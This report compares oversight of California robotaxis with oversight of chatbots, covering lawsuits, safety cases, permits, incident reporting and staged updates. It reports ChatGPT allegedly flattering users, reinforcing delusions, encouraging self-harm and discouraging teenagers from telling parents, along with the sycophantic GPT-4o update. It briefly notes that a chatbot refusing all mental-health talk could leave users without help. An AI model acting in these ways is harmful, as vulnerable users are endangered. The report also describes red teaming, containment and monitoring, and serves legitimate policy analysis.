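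Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

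OpenAI responded that it has built in protections for children and will continue to improve them. According to company figures reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), teenagers spend on average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or similar purposes. But an average gives little information about the few who talk to it for hours, and a teenager who uses it for homework may also confide in it, as Adam Raine did.

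Two days after the states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after what his father describes as a few conversations over three months. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him into philosophical discussions about suffering and death. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversations with ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, from which both are recovering.

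Court rulings so far have mostly concerned whether and where cases can proceed:

- In April 2026, a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar case in a state court, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports.
- That same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended for a few weeks. His former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and that she was in danger (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).
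- Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025), and allowed the suit to proceed. Character.AI later announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18.

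None of these rulings decides whether a chatbot caused anyone's death or illness. The complaints contain long extracts from conversations that would otherwise be private, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose those extracts, and OpenAI chooses which other extracts to quote in reply.

### Do chatbots cause delusions?

People who are becoming unwell may turn to chatbots more, because they sleep badly, withdraw from friends or want to discuss ideas that nobody else will listen to. Heavy use and delusions would then occur together even if the chatbot had no effect. Delusions also tend to draw on the technology of their time, so someone whose delusion concerns a chatbot might have become ill without chatbots. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of schizophrenic patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in some cases through invisible wires.

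Chance alone would produce many such cases. If one person in 5,000 developed psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would include 160,000 of 800 million users, many of whom would be talking to a chatbot as they became ill. The number of publicly known cases is far smaller. One review of psychiatrists' notes, which Moore and colleagues cite, found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

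Unlike the imaginary machine of 1919, a chatbot can answer. In the logs, chatbots often agreed with implausible beliefs, added details to them and told users that they had made great discoveries. This very likely influenced what the users thought. It is much less clear whether they would have recovered sooner, or never become ill, with a more sceptical chatbot. The randomised trials of chatbot use included too few vulnerable people to settle this.

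A chatbot could worsen a mental illness that it did not cause. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If people who are already unwell use chatbots more than others do, a design that is harmless for most users could still do a lot of damage. Sharma and colleagues found that problems were more common in conversations with vulnerable users. This could be because chatbots harm these users more, or because unwell people bring more distorted beliefs to the conversation.

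Chatbots may also help some people who are unwell. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial is good evidence that a specialised product can help, but it does not show that Therabot is as good as a human therapist or that a general chatbot would have the same effect. Moore and colleagues also cite a survey in which 24% of US adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. Some of them may have had no other help, so a chatbot that refused all such conversations could do harm too.

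The GPT-4o update offers a way to test whether a more sycophantic chatbot causes delusions or crises. OpenAI released the more sycophantic model to its users over two days and withdrew it a few days later, regardless of their mental health. If signs of delusion or crisis rose and fell with the update, earlier illness could not easily explain the pattern. A few days may be too short for a delusion to develop, and people may confide more in a friendlier chatbot, so no change, or a small one, would be hard to interpret. OpenAI has the data for this comparison but did not report one in its accounts of the update. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations, which could let them make such comparisons.

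## How developers and regulators decide that a system is ready

Someone has to decide whether a system is ready for release before crash statistics or chat logs can show how safe it is in use. Driverless car companies in California share that decision with two state agencies, while chatbot companies mostly make it themselves.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case, which assesses one particular system, from a company's general safety policy. Writing out the argument also helps other people find its weak points. Waymo says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and crash statistics as a check afterwards.

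In an invented example, the main claim is that a driverless car can carry passengers on Bay Area freeways, at up to 65 mph and in no worse than light rain, without putting anyone at more risk than a careful human driver would.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The car stays on permitted roads and in permitted weather | Route checks and trip logs |
| It avoids collisions in ordinary freeway traffic | Closed-course tests, simulation, supervised miles |
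| It keeps out of closed lanes and work zones | Staged and simulated closures, real closures met under supervision |
| If something fails, it stops safely or gets help in time | Tests with disabled sensors, or with many cars requesting help at once |
| The company finds new faults and fixes them before they recur | Incident records, tests of each fix |

The main claim holds only if all five supporting claims are true. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each one, and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only about 77% sure of the main claim (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

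The work-zone failures of April and May 2026 disproved the third claim, which depends on the car both recognising a closure and giving it enough weight. Waymo found faults in both. The fifth claim also proved false when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. That is more worrying, because a fix that does not work casts doubt on how the company tests its other fixes. The second claim could still be true, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

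The people who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review later found that those who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case is therefore much more useful if somebody with no stake in the release tries to refute it.

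### How a driverless car gets onto the road

In the US, manufacturers certify that their new cars meet federal standards and put them on the road without prior federal approval. NHTSA acts if it finds a defect later. States decide who may run driverless cars.

A company begins by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Waymo's first California permit for driverless testing covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph, by day and night (Automotive Fleet, *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2018). A company can easily exclude snow or a whole city from the domain, but roadworks are much harder to exclude because a car may detect a closure only when it reaches the cones.

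Tests on closed courses and in simulation come next, followed by tests on public roads with a trained driver in the car. California's current permits allow testing with a driver, then testing without one, then deployment (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). A light vehicle must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

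The 50,000-mile requirement can reveal a very bad system but can't show that a system is as safe as people. At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated, 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about 0.2 crashes over that distance and an 82% chance of having none. Heavy lorries must cover 500,000 miles in each phase, and Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the rules for them also require safety cases.

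To get a deployment permit, a company must certify that its cars can obey all the rules of the road. Waymo also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission before it can carry passengers in a new area such as San Diego (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*).

Once the cars are on the road, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report every crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury. California now requires the same reports from all permit holders, and would still require them if the federal order ended. It also requires companies to report their total mileage. If the DMV publishes these figures, analysts could then compare companies' crash rates in the state.

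Two other new reports cover problems that crash counts miss:

- **Immobilisations.** Companies must report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, for how long, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. The DMV used to learn of such cases from the news and social media. However, the rule covers only cars that a person has to drive or retrieve. A car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's advice and then drives on does not count, so many of the delays during San Francisco's power cut might have gone unreported.
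- **Hard braking.** Companies must report when a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph brakes harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more and loses at least 3 m/s. They must also say what it braked for. This could show whether driverless cars cause rear-end crashes by stopping for things that people would ignore, but the rule applies only to vehicles on testing permits, not to those in commercial service.

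Until April 2026, the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. It took away the developer Pony.ai's permit after a rounding error shut down a test car's driving software and the car hit a road divider in 2021. When Cruise's cars blocked traffic and emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV did not want to stop the whole service, so it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Now it can reduce a company's fleet, hours or operational design domain, or require a human in the car. It could take Waymo off freeways in November while letting it keep operating on city streets.

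Potter reports that before Waymo can return to California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The agency has set no date and has not said publicly what failure rate it would accept. Suppose it would accept one failure per 1,000 closures. By the rule used earlier for rare harm in trials, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive closures without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. It can collect some of them now, because it still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. But repeating the same closure 3,000 times would show little about how the system handles others, and after the June update failed, the DMV has good reason to ask for closures that Waymo's engineers did not choose.

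### How a chatbot reaches its users

A US company needs no permit to release a chatbot. At OpenAI, staff write one report on whether a new model's abilities have become dangerous and another on the safeguards. An internal safety group reviews both and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model (OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI then publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and known risks.

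Outside experts called red teamers also try to make a model misbehave before release. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before its launch. Such tests can change how a company releases a model. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance, and therefore needed stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

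Red teamers tested GPT-4o in 2024, but the update that made it sycophantic came the following spring. After withdrawing that update, OpenAI said it would treat faults in a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release. It later added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

OpenAI also releases models gradually and learns from how the public uses them, which ConductAtlas' *Iterative Deployment as Safety Methodology* records as a core part of the company's approach. Gradual release limits how many people a fault can reach, and no laboratory test reproduces months of real use. But users become test subjects, often without knowing it. Drivers near a robotaxi have not agreed to a test either, but a public agency has at least approved it on their behalf. If monitoring reveals a problem, a chatbot company can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

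OpenAI is also working towards safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model pursued the wrong goal.

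In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. The research safeguards are meant to contain the model. OpenAI trains its models without internet access and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff use calls for alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release calls for protection against misuse and misaligned behaviour at scale.

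These are serious risks, but a model could pass every containment test and still encourage a lonely user's delusions. A safety case for a companion chatbot would need a different main claim, for instance that a 15-year-old can talk to it every night for three months without being harmed. The trials and chat logs described earlier would support few steps in that argument.

OpenAI has given four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) some access to its systems to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Even with full access, an invited assessor could only advise or publish,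 whereas the DMV can take cars off the road.

### Legal duties for chatbot companies

Since 1 January 2026, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has covered chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if users might otherwise think it human. They must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue.

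From 1 July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. A rising number could mean that more users are in distress, that the software has become better at detecting distress, or that the service has grown. The state will struggle to distinguish between these explanations without a count of users or conversations.

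California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The Act mainly addresses catastrophes, which it defines as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers injuries from stolen models or loss of control, but a single suicide after months of conversation with a model would not normally qualify as a critical safety incident.

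The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include one person's death or serious harm to one person's health. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. A company has to report an incident only if its model directly or indirectly led to the harm, which is usually the point in dispute. Since August 2026, companies have also had to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

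OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company plans to meet the Californian and European rules on powerful models. It covers risks including cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation comes closest to the harms alleged in the lawsuits over ChatGPT, though a chatbot can reinforce a delusion without anybody intending to manipulate the user.

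### Should chatbot oversight copy driving?

The table compares robotaxis in California with general-purpose chatbots.

| | Robotaxis | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limit of use | Permitted areas, roads, speeds and weather | Company rules on age and content, but users can raise any subject |
| Count of exposure | Mileage reported to the state | User totals, when companies choose to announce them |
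| Compulsory incident reports | Crashes and immobilisations, plus hard braking in testing | Mainly catastrophic risks in California, serious incidents in the EU |
| Outsider who can restrict service | The DMV and the utilities commission | Courts, and in the EU the Commission and national authorities |

Regulators have occasionally restricted chatbots. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The following month it imposed a similar order on ChatGPT that lasted about four weeks. Both orders were blunt measures under privacy law, much like the DMV's options when it could only tolerate a company or remove its permit.

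The argument for copying driving's four safeguards is that none of them requires anyone to understand the inside of a neural network. A regulator could require a chatbot company to state whom a product is for, report hours of use by age group and report specified failures, so the public would no longer have to learn about failures mainly from lawsuits. The regulator could then switch off one feature for one group, such as romantic role-play for teenagers, and leave the rest running.

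Critics of this idea can object that conversation has no agreed human benchmark. Analysts can compare a robotaxi with other drivers on the same streets, but a chatbot might be replacing a therapist, a friend, a web search or nobody. This is a strong objection to publishing a single safety score. It matters less for restrictions, because regulators can act on clear failures without a human benchmark. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways because its cars repeatedly entered active work zones, and did not wait for a comparison with human drivers. Giving a suicidal teenager instructions for self-harm is a similarly clear failure, whatever a human listener would have done.

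A conversation can also move to any subject. A user who asks for help with an essay may mention suicide in the next message, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss it could leave the user with no help. Limiting users and features is more practical than limiting subjects. Character.AI, for example, ended open-ended role-play for under-18s. But enforcing that limit means finding out who is under 18, which may require all users to hand over more personal data.

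Privacy is the hardest problem. A crash usually happens on a public street, while a conversation about suicide may be the most private thing a person ever writes. Privacy is a good reason not to send full transcripts to a government agency, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. SB 243, for example, requires companies to report counts of referrals without information that identifies users. These totals depend on the company's own detection software, so an independent auditor would still need to check a sample of conversations, under strict confidentiality or with the users' consent.

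Driving oversight also has gaps. For example, NHTSA chose to keep its count of school-bus incidents confidential. Of the four safeguards, counting exposure seems the easiest for chatbot companies to adopt, since they already know how much people use their products.

### What a software update does to the evidence

A safety case describes one version of a system. After an update, old evidence still counts for the parts of the case that the change cannot affect, such as the strength of the brakes. It counts for less in the parts that the change might affect, which can be hard to identify in a trained network. Engineers can often trace which functions an edit to ordinary software affects, but retraining may alter every number in a network. A model trained to give warmer replies may therefore also become worse at correcting false beliefs. Waymo's school-bus fault also came with a software release.

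Developers cannot gather all the earlier evidence again for every software version. Waymo's 271 million miles took years to accumulate, and California's 50,000-mile requirements apply to permits, not software versions. Developers could keep the earlier evidence applicable by never updating the software, but then they could not fix known faults.

Companies retest each version on stored cases. Waymo says it collects difficult situations from the road, retrains its models on them and checks the results in simulation before release. After OpenAI paused internal use of a model that could work on its own for long periods, it built tests based on past failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because each step could look acceptable even when the outcome was not. Tests on stored cases are good at detecting old faults that have returned but are less likely to reveal new ones.

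In a staged release, developers look for new faults by giving an update to a small part of the fleet or user base first. This works well for faults that appear often. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 4 million miles a week and 5% of it gets the new software. Those cars would drive 200,000 miles in the first week, so a fault that appears once every 10,000 miles would appear about 20 times. But at Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, they would average only 0.13 injury crashes, or 0.27 if the update doubled the risk, and developers could not tell those apart from one week of driving. A small release can also miss a rare event entirely. Waymo's whole fleet entered work zones 13 times in 38 days that spring, so 5% of it would have averaged fewer than one entry.

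If a large chatbot company gives an update to 1% of its 800 million weekly users, 8 million people will try it in a week. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 12,000 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A 10% increase would add 1,200 people, far more than chance would produce, so the company could notice it by comparing these users with users on the old version. Detection errors should distort this comparison fairly little, because the same software checks both groups and makes roughly the same mistakes with each.

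A company testing an update has to measure the right outcome, but OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update measured whether people liked it. The test also has to run long enough. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment grew over a month, and a week would be too short to detect that. A company could detect such slow changes by keeping a random group of users on the old version for several months, although those users would also keep experiencing its faults.
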